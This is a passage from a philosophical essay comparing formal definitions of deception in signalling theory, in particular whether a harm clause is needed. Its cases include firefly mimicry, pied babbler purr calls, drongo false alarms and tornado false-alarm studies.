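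The sender would have preferred the receiver to know the truth, so Skyrms's sender-benefit condition is not met. But M1 gives her a higher payoff than M2, so selection will make using M1 in S2 more common. Fallis and Lewis therefore call this use deceptive. Once senders always use M1 in S2, the signal indicates only "S1 or S2". The receiver still gets nothing in S2, but the signal no longer makes his probabilities less accurate, so by their definition it is no longer deceptive.

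### The firefly that does not deceive

The same thing happens with the *Photuris* firefly. Suppose a male *Photinus* is flying over a patch of grass that holds a female of his own species with probability 0.15, a female *Photuris* with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.8. Both kinds of female always answer his flash, so when he sees an answer the probabilities become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If a *Photuris* answered, the probability of the true state has risen fivefold and his Brier score has improved from 1.57 to 1.13. He flies down because he has a good chance of finding a mate, and the *Photuris* eats him.

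Fallis and Lewis accept the result. When the mimicry was new, they say, the flash misled males by making a mate seem much more probable than a predator. At equilibrium, when the male's response already reflects how often mimics send the flash, the flash only rules out the possibility that nobody is there. They call the female sneaky, but hold that failing to reveal the whole truth is not always deception.

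They considered two solutions. The first was to broaden the definition of misleading, but then finding nothing under the third cup would count as misleading the player. The second, which Fallis had adopted in 2015, was to drop the requirement that the signal mislead, so that preventing someone from becoming better informed would be enough for deception. They rejected this because most philosophers distinguish deceiving people from keeping them in the dark.

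Restoring the harm clause would not help, since the male firefly is clearly worse off. The problem comes from measuring deception by accuracy alone, and it is serious because the firefly is one of the cases the formal definitions were meant to capture.

### Function instead of payoffs

Artiga and Paternotte define deception without requiring that the sender gain or the receiver lose. They want one account for people and other animals, partly because it is often hard to tell whether monkeys and apes deceive intentionally. They also want the account to agree, other things being equal, with what scientists and ordinary speakers call deception. Human lies, which occur with every combination of gain and loss, therefore count as evidence about deception in general. Artiga and Paternotte extend a fourfold classification of lies by the economists Erat and Gneezy to other species.

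| | Receiver gains | Receiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender gains | Mutualistic: a guest praises a bad meal and both enjoy the evening | Selfish: a *Photuris* female lures a male and eats him |
| Sender loses | Altruistic: a dying man treats his friends badly so that they will miss him less | Spiteful: a worker ant gets other workers to kill their own queen |

The dying man is a character in the film *Love Me No More*. The ant is imaginary, though red fire ants do sometimes kill queens that lack a particular gene. Artiga and Paternotte picture a worker that marks a queen with an intruder's scent, at the risk of getting the scent on itself. The workers fooled by the scent then kill a relative. Their human example of spite, someone who spreads a damaging rumour at the risk of being thought a gossip, is less convincing because the rumour hurts the person it is about and not necessarily those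 who believe it. A negotiator who lies to wreck a deal that both sides need would be a better example.

Because their definition leaves out payoffs, they use function to separate deception from error. On the theory they adopt, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone made it for that. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function, because selection favoured hearts for pumping.

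A state is then deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state in someone and it does cause one. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm misinforms the others, but alarm calls exist because they have often enough been right, so misinforming is not the function of its call. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had that function because he intended it to misinform, and it deceived those who believed it. The definition also covers things that are hardly signals, such as the structures on passion flowers that resemble butterfly eggs and so discourage butterflies from laying eggs there.

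The account also predicts that deceivers will mostly gain and the deceived will mostly lose, which is the pattern that makes the harm clause attractive. This prediction holds where false information leads to worse choices, as it tends to, and where a trait acquires its function because its effects benefit its bearer, as is usual. Field biologists can therefore still look for gains and losses as signs of deception, even though neither is part of what deception is. Fallis and Lewis's definition requires one particular explanation, the sender's benefit. A function implies only that there is some explanation, which could be a benefit to the sender, a benefit to her relatives or somebody's intention.

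Functions take time to form, however, whereas McWhirter's definition can apply as soon as some senders use a signal differently from the rest. Artiga and Paternotte say that if a mutation suddenly made part of a population misuse a signal, this would be more like a collective error until selection had begun to maintain it. By Fallis and Lewis's measure, the firefly's mimicry misled males at first and stopped misleading them when it became established. On the function account, by contrast, the mimicry can become deceptive only by becoming established.

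Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception can acquire a function even if receivers soon evolve ways to detect it, because recent selection is enough and a trait need not spread to the whole population. For example, only a minority of male scorpion flies imitate females to get food from other males, but the imitation is still an adaptation.

### What counts as misinformation

Artiga and Paternotte at first left open what a misinformative state is, and offered Skyrms's notion as one possibility. Birch found that this reading faces the problem of the information bottleneck. In the game where a helpful sender has to use M1 for both S1 and S2, selection would maintain M1 because of the state it puts the receiver in, and in S2 that state is misinformative in Skyrms's sense. M1 would then have the function of causing a misinformative state, and so would count as deceptive. Skyrms excludes this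 case by requiring that the sender benefit, a condition Artiga and Paternotte have given up.

They could argue that selection might favour M1 for ruling out S3 and not for raising the probability of S1, just as the heart's function is pumping and not thumping, although the two always go together. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the receiver would choose a different act if he were sure of S2. The raised probability of S1 is therefore part of why he acts as he does.

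If the function account used accuracy instead of Skyrms's notion, it would no longer count M1 as deception, but it would also stop counting the firefly's flash, which leaves the male's probabilities more accurate than before. The account therefore gets one of the two cases wrong with either measure.

Artiga and Paternotte now say, in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), that a deceptive state has the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something that would normally cause a true one. A lie, for instance, copies what an honest speaker would say. The receiver's representation has to be false, but the signal doesn't, because a true statement can deceive. For example, someone who knows that his listener distrusts him can truthfully say that a road is dangerous, and the listener will conclude that it is safe.

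Their test case is the monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste bad, so birds learn to avoid both. A bird that sees one can't tell which it is, and seeing either raises the probability that it is the other. On the new account, the resemblance hides part of the truth but doesn't produce a false representation, so it isn't deceptive.

This solution needs a theory of what a state represents that rules out the male firefly's state meaning "a mate or a predator", since that would always be true. On one of several candidates that Artiga and Paternotte mention, a state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of detecting. The male's mechanism evolved because approaching *Photinus* females led to mating, so his state represents a *Photinus* female, and it is false when a *Photuris* produced the flash, however common *Photuris* are. In the bottleneck,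 the receiver's response has served him in both S1 and S2, so his state represents "S1 or S2" and is true.

Others have moved the same way. According to Artiga and Paternotte, Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, look for a signal's meaning in the part of the game where sender and receiver have common interests. Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, now hold that mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver, and they explain this with a new account of what signals mean.

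With this repair, an organism without representations can't be deceived, which may exclude bacteria. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have a minimal kind of cognition, and that if they don't, their signalling only resembles deception, sharing features such as a loss to the receiver.

A less obvious drawback is that the account again depends on benefits to the receiver, at least on the theory about mechanisms. The firefly's state and the bottleneck receiver's state represent different things because different responses benefited receivers in the past. This is much weaker than a harm clause, since a receiver can still benefit today from a false state, as the student does. But if a misleading signal regularly helped receivers in some situation, their response would in time acquire the function of dealing with that situation, and the signal would no longer produce a false state.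 Cooperative deception between animals would then tend to turn into honest signalling. Artiga and Paternotte give a different reason to expect little altruistic deception in nature, which is that it is probably evolutionarily unstable.

### People who deceive without intending to

On the function account, human deception is the case where an intention supplies the function. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that people, like fireflies, can also deceive without any intention to mislead. He separates the result of a behaviour from its function. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead gets rid of predators (the result) by misleading them (the function). The result explains why the snake plays dead, but only the misleading makes it deception. The snake can therefore also deceive an onlooker that isn't a predator, although it gains nothing from doing so.

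People may intend the result of their behaviour without knowing its function. Krstić calls such behaviour deceptive, and reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead. In one of his examples, a middle-aged television presenter wears make-up because he wants to look younger and thinks his job demands it. In another, women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to enlarge their pupils because they thought large pupils were beautiful. Krstić favours the explanation that men found large pupils attractive because pupils widen with sexual arousal, so the drops worked by giving a false impression of arousal, which the women didn't know.

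The belladonna case depends on that explanation. If Venetian men simply liked large pupils, the drops misled nobody about anything that mattered. Krstić also has to answer a charge of circularity, since he uses such cases to support his theory and uses the theory to show that they are cases of deception. He replies that Skyrms's and Birch's approaches would classify them the same way. This helps against critics who already accept a biological definition, but does little against those who think human deception requires an intention, because neither Skyrms nor Birch requires one.

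The extension matters for kind falsehoods because well-meaning people are likely to be thinking about the result. Someone who always tells sick friends that they look better may only want to cheer them up. If the habit persists because the friends believe the speaker, it is deceptive on Krstić's account, even if the speaker has never thought of it as misleading and the friends are glad to hear it.

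## Protective false signals: a bird's food call and the well-meant alarm

Cooperative deception is familiar among people, but Artiga and Paternotte could offer only invented examples in other animals. Birch has found a real one, a food call that a southern African bird uses to draw its young away from predators. Whether the call counts as deception depends on his definition, which requires neither harm to the receiver nor benefit to the sender. The definition also avoids the need to measure how accurate the receiver's probabilities are or to work out what the signal means.

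### Birch's four conditions

Birch's idea is that a deceiver exploits a response that the receiver has for some other reason. On his definition, a signal S sent in state X is deceptive if and only if:

- S gets the receiver to do something, B, in X;
- the receiver does B in X not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other state, X′, and S raises the probability of X′;
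- the sender sends S in X as part of a strategy;
- selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that come from receivers doing B in X.

The "because" in the second condition refers to history. Past benefits of doing B in X′ must have shaped the receiver's behaviour, through natural selection or learning, and past benefits of doing B in X must not have. Birch mentions the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that gives false alarm calls near meerkats and takes the food they drop. Meerkats run from alarm calls because running has saved them from real predators, and running from a drongo's false alarm has never benefited them. The drongo's habit persists because it gets drongos food.

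The *Photuris* firefly also qualifies as a deceiver, however common the mimics are. The male flies towards the flash because flying towards such flashes has led other males to mates, and it makes no difference that the flash improves his estimate of the chance that a predator is there. A helpful sender who must use one signal for two states does not qualify, because the response to that signal has benefited receivers in both.

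The second condition replaces the harm clause in keeping honest but ambiguous signals from counting as deception, and the last two replace the sender-benefit condition in excluding accidents. The fourth condition mentions payoffs, but they can go to the sender, the receiver or a relative of either. The receiver can therefore gain from being deceived, as long as gains of that kind are not why he responds.

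The word "benefits" still needs a baseline, and Birch doesn't give one. In the game of the Terrestrial, Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females, a male who gets M1 goes to the beach, where he gets 8 if the female is Amphibious. Compared with not mating at all, he benefits from going to the beach with either type, so M1 is honest but ambiguous. But with no signal he would have gone to the water and got 10 with the Amphibious female. Compared with that, he benefits from the beach only when the female is Terrestrial, and the Amphibious female's M1 meets all four conditions. Even without a harm clause, whether a signal counts as deceptive can depend on what we compare the receiver's payoff with.

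### The purr call

Southern pied babblers live in family groups in the Kalahari and spend most of the day on the ground, digging for insects and other small prey. All the adults help feed the young. A few days before the chicks leave the nest, adults begin to give a soft purr when they bring food, and the chicks come to associate the sound with being fed. Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, found that nestlings begged when they heard recorded purrs and that chicks that had left the nest approached purring adults. Nestlings were more likely to beg at a purr if they had not eaten recently.

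In an experiment published the next year, the same researchers tested whether nestlings learn this association. Nestlings do not normally respond to purrs until they are about 13 days old. When the researchers played purrs during feeding visits on days 9 to 11, the nestlings were responding by day 11. Purrs played between feeds on the same days did not have this effect. According to the science journalist Milius, Raihani concluded that adults teach their chicks that the sound means food.

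Adults go on purring after the young can feed themselves, and this use appears to be honest. Radford and Ridley (2006, *Recruitment Calling*) watched 48 adults in 12 groups for 193 hours. An adult foraging alone purred about once every 100 minutes, and only where food was plentiful and easy to share, such as at a termite nest. They also gave dominant males from ten groups half a boiled egg yolk. Eight of the ten purred when the yolk was crumbled, and two when it was in one piece.

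Of 108 recorded purrs, 82 brought another bird within 20 seconds. Fledglings came more often than adults and sooner, after about 10 seconds compared with 17. The 27 fledglings that joined a purring adult found food faster there than at their earlier patches, whereas 13 that ignored a purr did no better at the next patch they chose. Young babblers therefore benefit from following purrs to food.

Adults also purr without food in the first days after the young leave the nest, especially on the day they leave. They do so when moving between feeding places and in the minutes after an alarm call. Fledglings that approach the purring adult move away from the nest and from where the predator appeared, so they benefit even though they get nothing to eat. When Raihani and Ridley played back purrs recorded with and without food, the young responded to both in the same way, which suggests that they expected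 food each time.

On Birch's account, this use of the purr meets all four conditions. It brings the fledgling to the adult, and the fledgling comes because doing so has led to food, not because it has learned to come when there is a predator. From the fledgling's perspective, the purr raises the probability that the adult has food. Adults do this regularly, and the habit has probably lasted because it saves young birds, usually their relatives.

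The fledglings have already heard an accurate signal, since the alarm call before the purr was a response to the predator, but they can't yet respond to alarm calls as adults do. This makes the case a natural version of the caretaker's fire alarm, in which the receiver would not make good use of the truth and the sender has a false signal that produces roughly the right response. A definition of deception that requires harm would exclude this case.

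### Does the purr only mean "come here"?

The purr would not be deceptive if it meant only "come here." Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?* compares it to the whistle a teacher blows to assemble pupils, and nobody thinks the whistle is a lie when no treat follows. Adults use the purr to lead fledglings to food, to new foraging places and out of danger, and in each case the young bird should approach.

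Engesser, Ridley and Townsend (2017) provide some evidence against this reading in *Element repetition rates encode functionally distinct information*. They recorded 40 purring events by 20 birds in 11 groups. In 39 of these, a bird approached a stationary caller. The caller handed over prey in 20 cases and was at a patch with food to share in 17, so only 2 approaches led to no food. In the remaining event, the caller purred while moving 30 metres to a new site, and the group followed.

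Babblers also have a separate call for moving, the cluck, which repeats the same sound as the purr two or three times instead of about 17. Several birds cluck before the group leaves for a new foraging site, and the group tends to go farther when more of them cluck. An adult that needed only to get others moving might therefore cluck instead of purring. This argument is not conclusive, because clucks seem to coordinate a whole group over several minutes, and Engesser and colleagues did not test whether a bird that has just left the nest responds to them.

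In each of ten groups, Radford and Ridley played recordings of a purr and a contact call from the same bird. A bird approached the speaker in eight of the purr trials and two of the contact call trials. This rules out the idea that babblers approach any familiar voice, but it would fit a special call for summoning others. The effect of hunger on begging is harder to reconcile with a call that only summons, since a hungry bird has no more reason to respond to one than a fed bird does. But that result comes from nestlings, and the same test on fledglings after an alarm would be more informative.

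Radford and Ridley suggest another reading in which the purr is honest. Callers often threaten or attack adults that respond to a purr, but are less likely to do this to fledglings. The purr might therefore indicate that a young bird can approach without being chased off, rather than that there is food it has missed. If so, the purr would also be true after an alarm. When they wrote, nobody had tested which reading was correct.

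Birch's definition avoids part of this dispute because it depends on why fledglings come, not on what the purr means. Under this definition, the rival reading has to claim that fledglings approach because approaching has benefited them in several ways in the past, including by keeping them safe. This is implausible for a bird that has just left the nest, since it has heard the purr mostly while being fed. It is more plausible a few weeks later, when the bird has followed purrs to new places and away from danger many times. The case for deception is therefore strongest in the first days, which is also when adults purr most often without food.

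If fledglings that follow purrs after an alarm survive more often, selection may have favoured birds that learn to follow purrs easily, partly because doing so protects them from predators. The benefit in X would then help explain the response after all. Birch says that selection for approaching in the presence of a predator doesn't explain what fledglings do, but the experiments show only that individual birds learn the response from food. They can't show why babblers learn it so easily.

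### Cooperative, possibly altruistic, and rare

Birch is confident that the purr after an alarm is cooperative deception, because the fledglings gain and the habit has probably lasted for that reason. He leaves open whether it is altruistic. In biology, an altruistic act lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction, and a parent that saves its offspring increases its lifetime reproduction. Only purrs from other members of the group could be altruistic, and only if purring lowers the caller's lifetime reproduction.

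A call might draw the predator's attention to the caller. This can't happen often, since the fledgling is on its way to the caller and would be in danger too. Birch thinks even a rare risk would probably make calling harmful to the caller overall, because he sees no benefit to it that would outweigh the risk. There is some evidence that purring harms adults in another way, since those that purred most at the nest gained the least weight, according to Discover Wildlife. But weight gain in one breeding season doesn't measure lifetime reproduction, and these purrs accompanied food.

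Radford and Ridley, writing about purrs that lead fledglings to food, suggest benefits that Birch doesn't weigh. They point out that anything that keeps young alive enlarges the group, and members of larger groups may be safer from predators and do better in contests with neighbouring groups. A helper that saves a fledgling from a hawk gains a future companion in the same way. If that gain is larger than the risk of calling, the deception is mutualistic. Measuring the two would take many years of records on individual birds.

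Birch thinks biologists may have missed other cases because field reports describe the behaviour without calling it deception. Raihani and Ridley, for example, never called the purr deceptive in print. But he also suspects that the cases really are rare, because the sender must be better prepared for the situation than the receiver. Adults and their young meet this requirement only briefly, until the young gain experience.

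More recent work on false alarms in birds has not clearly added another case in which the deceived benefits. *Male lyrebirds create a complex acoustic illusion of a mobbing flock during courtship and copulation* (Dalziell and colleagues, 2021) describes males that imitate a flock harassing a predator when a female is about to leave without mating. If the sound makes her stay because staying put is safer near a real predator, it fits Birch's conditions, but the male is more likely to benefit than she is.

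### An alarm for a hidden predator

Artiga and Paternotte imagine a few animals warning the others of a hidden predator with the call for a different predator. The example shows how hard Birch's conditions are to meet between adults. Artiga and Paternotte classify the alarm as altruistic deception because calling makes the caller easier to spot. It could spread if it saves enough of the caller's relatives to make up for the risk.

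They consider the objection that the call has changed its meaning and now indicates that one of two predators is near. They answer that the escape is not adapted to the hidden predator and is only better than standing still. They add that a signal used for two states that require different acts is misinformative on Skyrms's account. This second reply is weak, because by that standard any helpful sender with too few signals spreads misinformation, and the objector claims that the caller is such a sender.

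Which of Birch's conditions the call meets changes over time. When the first callers appear, the others flee only because fleeing has saved them from the old predator, so the second condition holds. But selection has not yet maintained the callers' habit, so the fourth condition fails. Over the generations, encounters with the hidden predator favour both calling and fleeing. By the time selection has clearly maintained the callers' strategy, the hearers probably also flee because fleeing has saved them from the hidden predator, which makes the call an honest alarm for both predators.

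The two conditions could both hold for a while in between, and for longer if hearers fled the old predator so reliably that selection had little left to act on. Artiga and Paternotte say that deception doesn't have to survive at equilibrium to count, and a temporary case is enough to refute a definition that rules such cases out. The babblers' deception can last because every brood starts with no experience and learns to associate the purr with food, so adults can use the same trick on each new generation.

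### One alarm and a policy of alarms

In all these cases, the receiver benefits from a single signal on a single occasion. A receiver who hears many signals from the same sender can also learn from their outcomes, so a false alarm that helps him once may change how he responds to later signals. In Engesser and colleagues' sample, 37 of 39 approaches led to food. If most purrs led to nothing, fledglings would presumably stop coming, whether for food or for safety.

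Suppose a hearer loses 1 if he flees, which makes him completely safe, and 20 if he is caught. He should flee whenever the chance of being caught is above 0.05. But he thinks he would lose only 5 if caught, so he flees only if he puts the chance above 0.2. The sender knows the real loss and sees a 0.1 chance that he will be caught if he stays. If she reports this accurately, he stays and loses 2 on average. If she convinces him that the chance is 0.9, he flees and loses 1, so her exaggeration leaves him better off by 1 on average.

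Now suppose she does this every time, so that the same alarm covers mild dangers of 0.1 and serious ones of 0.9, and that he learns from experience how often each occurs. If a share s of the alarms are serious, the chance of being caught after an alarm is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s,

which is above 0.2 only if s is more than 1/8. Once serious dangers make up one alarm in eight or fewer, he stops fleeing. At each serious danger he then loses 18 on average instead of 1, so the policy costs him 17 every time the alarm really matters. The following table gives his average total losses over 100 dangers.

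| The sender's policy | 20 serious, 80 mild | 10 serious, 90 mild |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives an alarm | 520 | 360 |
| Gives an alarm for serious dangers only | 180 | 190 |
| Gives the same alarm for every danger | 100 | 360 |

With 20 serious dangers in 100, the hearer puts the chance of serious danger at 0.26 after each alarm and flees every time, which is his best choice. With 10 in 100, he puts it at 0.18 and ignores the alarm, so he is no better off than if nobody had warned him. Ignoring it is a mistake, because he loses 3.6 on average by staying and 1 by fleeing. He makes it because he underrates the danger. The same error gave the sender a reason to exaggerate and is the only reason the exaggeration helps him, but it also makes him stop heeding alarms sooner than he should.

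A careful sender could do better by exaggerating only some of the mild dangers. With 10 serious dangers, she can raise the alarm for up to 69 of the 90 mild ones and he will still respond, which cuts his losses to 121. To do so she has to know his threshold and keep count, and no one else can be giving false alarms. If she could convince him that being caught means a loss of 20, he would flee from every danger for a total loss of 100, and she wouldn't have to mislead him.

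Whether an alarm meets a harm clause can depend on whether we assess the alarm alone or the policy it belongs to. An exaggerated warning that the hearer believes leaves him better off, but a policy of exaggeration that teaches him to ignore warnings can leave him much worse off than honesty would have. If a definition requires a signal to be systematic, it seems we should assess the policy, yet the usual versions of the clause still compare payoffs in the particular state in which the sender sends the signal.

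Drongos use false alarms to steal food from sociable weavers. But they also give genuine calls when keeping watch, and weavers spend more time feeding and less time looking out for predators when a drongo is with them. The arrangement as a whole may therefore not harm the weaver, even though each false alarm that fools it does.

Receivers such as pied babblers learn to discount false alarms. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) played drongo alarms to babblers and found that the babblers responded less when the same alarm was repeated, but kept responding when the type of alarm changed. Wild drongos also switch calls when they repeatedly try to rob the same victim.

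### Do people stop responding?

Public warnings may have the same effect on people. Researchers have studied tornado warnings in the United States most closely. About three-quarters of these are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area they cover.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They attribute this to people taking shelter more slowly after hearing many false alarms. However, they did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with poor warnings may also differ in ways that their statistics did not capture.

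In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people directly and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual record. This is puzzling if people keep track of how often alarms turn out to be serious, as the hearer does in the worked example.

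*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such loss in four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false ones. The surveys rely on what people say they do, which may be more cautious than what they do during a warning.

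In a laboratory study reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave participants advice on whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, though slightly lowering the false alarm rate made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing temperatures improved both their compliance and their decisions. This supports honest warnings over exaggerated ones, at least when people have time to consider a probability and only points in an experiment are at stake.

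The evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes weaken people's response, but probably not as suddenly as in the example. A single hearer with a fixed threshold switches from always fleeing to never fleeing, but people in a town have different thresholds, and some will shelter at almost any warning because going down to the basement is so little trouble. The town's response would therefore fall gradually, and modest exaggeration might do more good than harm for a long time.

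Most of these false alarms were errors or reasonable warnings of tornadoes that never formed, not deception. A forecaster who sees a one-in-four chance of a tornado can honestly issue a warning, and three in four such warnings will be false alarms. The studies therefore measure how people respond to warnings that are often wrong, not how they respond to learning that officials have deliberately exaggerated. An exaggeration that nobody discovers looks like an error, so the studies are a fair guide to its effects. If people discover it, they have reason to doubt the sender's motives as well as her forecasts, and their response to warnings could fall much further.

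## The case for keeping the clause in a technical definition

People who lose by heeding false alarms have a reason to stop, unlike people who gain. A similar difference among animals gives biologists a reason to keep the harm clause. A male *Photinus* that could tell a predator's flash from a mate's would live longer, so selection favours males that look more closely. A fledgling babbler that could tell when a purr came without food would gain nothing by ignoring that purr and staying near the predator. Someone who studies how signals change over generations may well want different words for the two cases.

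A defender of the clause would reserve the technical term "deception" for conflicts, where one party gains from the other's mistake, and would use a different term for the fledgling's case.

### Harm as a substitute for meaning

Maynard Smith and Harper's definition can be applied without deciding what a signal means. A drongo's false alarm is deceptive by their test because running from alarm calls usually benefits meerkats, but running from this one benefits the drongo and makes a meerkat lose its meal.

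A biologist can estimate how much food the meerkat loses, but it would be much harder to show that the drongo's call is false. The call is false if it means "predator", neither true nor false if it means "run", and true if it means "a predator or a hungry drongo". Watching who calls and who runs may never settle which translation is right. Birch agrees with Maynard Smith and Harper about avoiding content in the definition. He thinks an animal signal has content that can be false, like a sentence's, only in special circumstances, roughly when a population has almost settled on a separate signal for each state but still deviates a little.

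Birch takes "at the receiver's expense" to mean that the receiver survives less well or has fewer offspring. On the usual biological definitions, behaviour that harms its recipient cannot be cooperative, so keeping the clause makes "cooperative deception" a contradiction in terms. The babblers' purr then looks like an ordinary signal with two uses, since approaching the adult benefits the fledgling both when there is food and when there is a predator. This description leaves out how the fledgling came to respond, which is what interests Birch, but it is correct about who benefits.

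### Which losses change the receiver's behaviour

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed defining deception by its effect on the signalling system. Some uses of a signal help to keep the system going, while deceptive uses, "if more common, would undermine it". If drongos gave an alarm at every meerkat meal, for example, running away would soon do the meerkats more harm than good.

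Fallis and Lewis turn this idea into a test. A sender's use of a signal in a given state is deceptive if, as she becomes more likely to use it in that state and the rest of her strategy stays fixed, the receiver would at some point do better with a different response. They then show that the test gives the wrong answer in the game with the three types of female. An Amphibious female who sends M1 two times in nine makes the male's probabilities less accurate. But if she sent it every time, he would still get 8 at the beach and could not do better elsewhere, so the test classifies her signal as honest. It classifies M2 as deceptive, even though she sends it seven times in nine and it mostly indicates her true type. If she sent M2 more than eight times in nine, the male would do better to go to the water, as he would with no signal at all.

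The male in this game does worse than one who knows the truth but better, on average, than one who gets no signals. He therefore has no reason to stop listening, although he would gain from telling the two types apart. An average loss compared with getting no signals suggests that receivers will stop responding, while a loss compared with knowing the truth suggests that they will get better at distinguishing the states, if they can. Anyone who defends the harm clause for its predictions should say which loss they mean.

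The prediction can also fail for receivers who misjudge their own interests. The hearer in the worked example on alarms stopped obeying warnings that would have helped him because he underestimated what he would lose. Natural selection acts on animals' actual losses across generations, so the argument is safer for animals than for people.

### Using a signal differently from everyone else

McWhirter's account, in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies when receivers know how senders in general use a signal but not how this sender uses it. As Fallis and Lewis set out the conditions, a sender G misuses the signal M in state q if

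- P(q | M from G) > P(q | M from the average sender), and
- P(q′ | M from G) < P(q′ | M from the average sender) for some other state q′.

When a signal is usually true but false in a particular case, a receiver who relies on the average gives too little probability to the truth and too much to something false. Fallis and Lewis give the examples of someone falsely saying "I am innocent" or "I love you" in a population where most people who say so are telling the truth.

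This scheme can also describe the student and her tutor. Suppose there are 20 students in a class, and each asks a tutor whether her essay is the worst. The average tutor truthfully says no to 19 of them and also says no to the last one a quarter of the time. A student who hears "no" from an average tutor therefore has a 1 in 77 chance, about 1.3%, of having written the worst essay. One especially kind tutor always says no, so after her answer the chance is still 1 in 20, or 5%. A student who cannot tell the tutors apart will estimate the chance at 1.3%, and if her essay is the worst, the kind tutor has misused the word "no".

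Whether the tutor has also deceived the student depends on their payoffs, because McWhirter keeps both of Skyrms's conditions. If the student loses a chance to rewrite the essay and the tutor gains an easier afternoon, this is deception. If the student is better off, it is misuse without deception. A common complaint about the harm clause is that it leaves kind falsehoods without a description, but McWhirter's account classes them as misuse, which does not imply that they are innocent.

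Misuse alone would be a poor definition of deception, so the definition also needs a condition on the parties' interests. Birch points out that a sender may depart from the average because she has found a way to convey more. In a numerical case from Fallis and Lewis, M1 from the average sender moves the receiver from 1/3 on each of three states (S1, S2 and S3) to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. One sender uses M1 in S1 and S2 and never in S3. When she sends it in S1, both conditions for misuse hold, since M1 from her would justify putting 1/2 on S1 and nothing on S3. But the receiver has moved towards the truth, and her signal is more informative than the usual one. Requiring that one party gain and the other lose excludes most senders like her and restricts the term "deception" to cases where the parties' interests conflict.

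The weak point of McWhirter's account is the comparison with the average. If all Amphibious females send M1 two times in nine, none of them departs from the average, so none misuses the signal, although Fallis and Lewis think this is plainly deception. Likewise, if all the adults in a population purr after alarms, as seems likely, none of them is misusing the call, and the account excludes the case whether or not the fledglings benefit.

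### When a signal has content and the clause stays

Shea and colleagues give simple signals a content that can be false, but their account still depends on payoffs, as a harm clause does. They distinguish what a signal indicates statistically from what keeps the signalling going. When a vervet monkey gives a certain call, others run for the trees. Most of these calls might be false alarms, but running for the trees helps only when there is a snake, so the call means "snake". Shea and colleagues therefore count a state towards a signal's content only if it leaves both parties above their baselines, which are their average payoffs without signals.

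Their example of real deception is a mating game in which a quarter of the males are high-quality. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality male, and 1 for refusing. Any male gets 2 for mating and 1 otherwise. Males can give a display, which lowers the payoff by 1/4 for high-quality males and by 1/2 for low-quality males. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males display, a third of the low-quality males do, and females accept displaying males half the time. A displaying male is then equally likely to be of either quality, so a female averages 1 whether she accepts or refuses. A low-quality male also averages 1 whether he displays or not.

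The display means "high quality" because both parties average more than 1 only when the male is high quality. When a low-quality male displays and the female accepts, he gets 1.5 after the cost of the display and she gets 0. Shea and colleagues call this deception. If she refuses, it is only attempted deception, because deception requires success.

Birch finds it puzzling that the definition requires harm as well as false content, since the usual reason for requiring harm is to avoid requiring false content. The harm clause makes almost no difference here. If a state is outside a signal's content, at least one of the two parties is not above baseline in that state. So if the signal is false and the sender has gained, the receiver has either broken even or lost, and the harm clause excludes only the cases where he broke even.

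Deleting the harm clause from this definition would therefore not include any receiver who gains relative to the same baseline. Birch considers dropping the sender-benefit condition too, so that false content is enough for deception. Receivers could then gain from being deceived if the sender did not gain, or if the receiver's gain was measured against something other than the baseline. He takes this as a sign that Shea and colleagues could be more open to cooperative deception than their official definition suggests.

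If false content alone were enough for deception, a sender who was doing her best could count as a deceiver. In Shea and colleagues' own game with too few signals, the helpful sender uses M1 for both S1 and S2, and in S2 each party gets 4. The best the receiver can do without signals also averages 4. Because the payoff in S2 does not exceed that average, S2 is not part of M1's content, so M1 means "S1" and is false whenever she sends it in S2. Shea and colleagues do not list this among their examples of false content, but it follows from how they assign content. The payoff conditions prevent the case from counting as deception, because the sender has gained nothing and the receiver has lost nothing. Birch objects to Artiga and Paternotte's account because it counts a sender who is doing her best as a deceiver.

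This account of content has other problems. Signals have this sort of content only at an equilibrium, so a predator's new mimicry could not be deceptive in the early generations, when it misleads its prey most. Shea and colleagues also discuss the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of costly begging between relatives. At some of its equilibria, both parties do worse than they would with no signals, so no state is above baseline for both. The signals therefore have no content and cannot be false. Shea and colleagues suggest that a more local baseline might help, but leave the problem open.

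### Definitions made for a purpose

The US Federal Trade Commission deliberately narrows the meaning of "deceptive" by requiring that a practice be material, which means likely to affect what consumers choose. A car salesman who falsely says he likes a customer's hat has deceived the customer in the ordinary sense, but that is no reason to reject the requirement, because his lie doesn't threaten the buyers whom the rules protect. A biologist who wants to explain how receivers defend themselves could use the same reasoning to justify restricting "deception" to signals that harm receivers.

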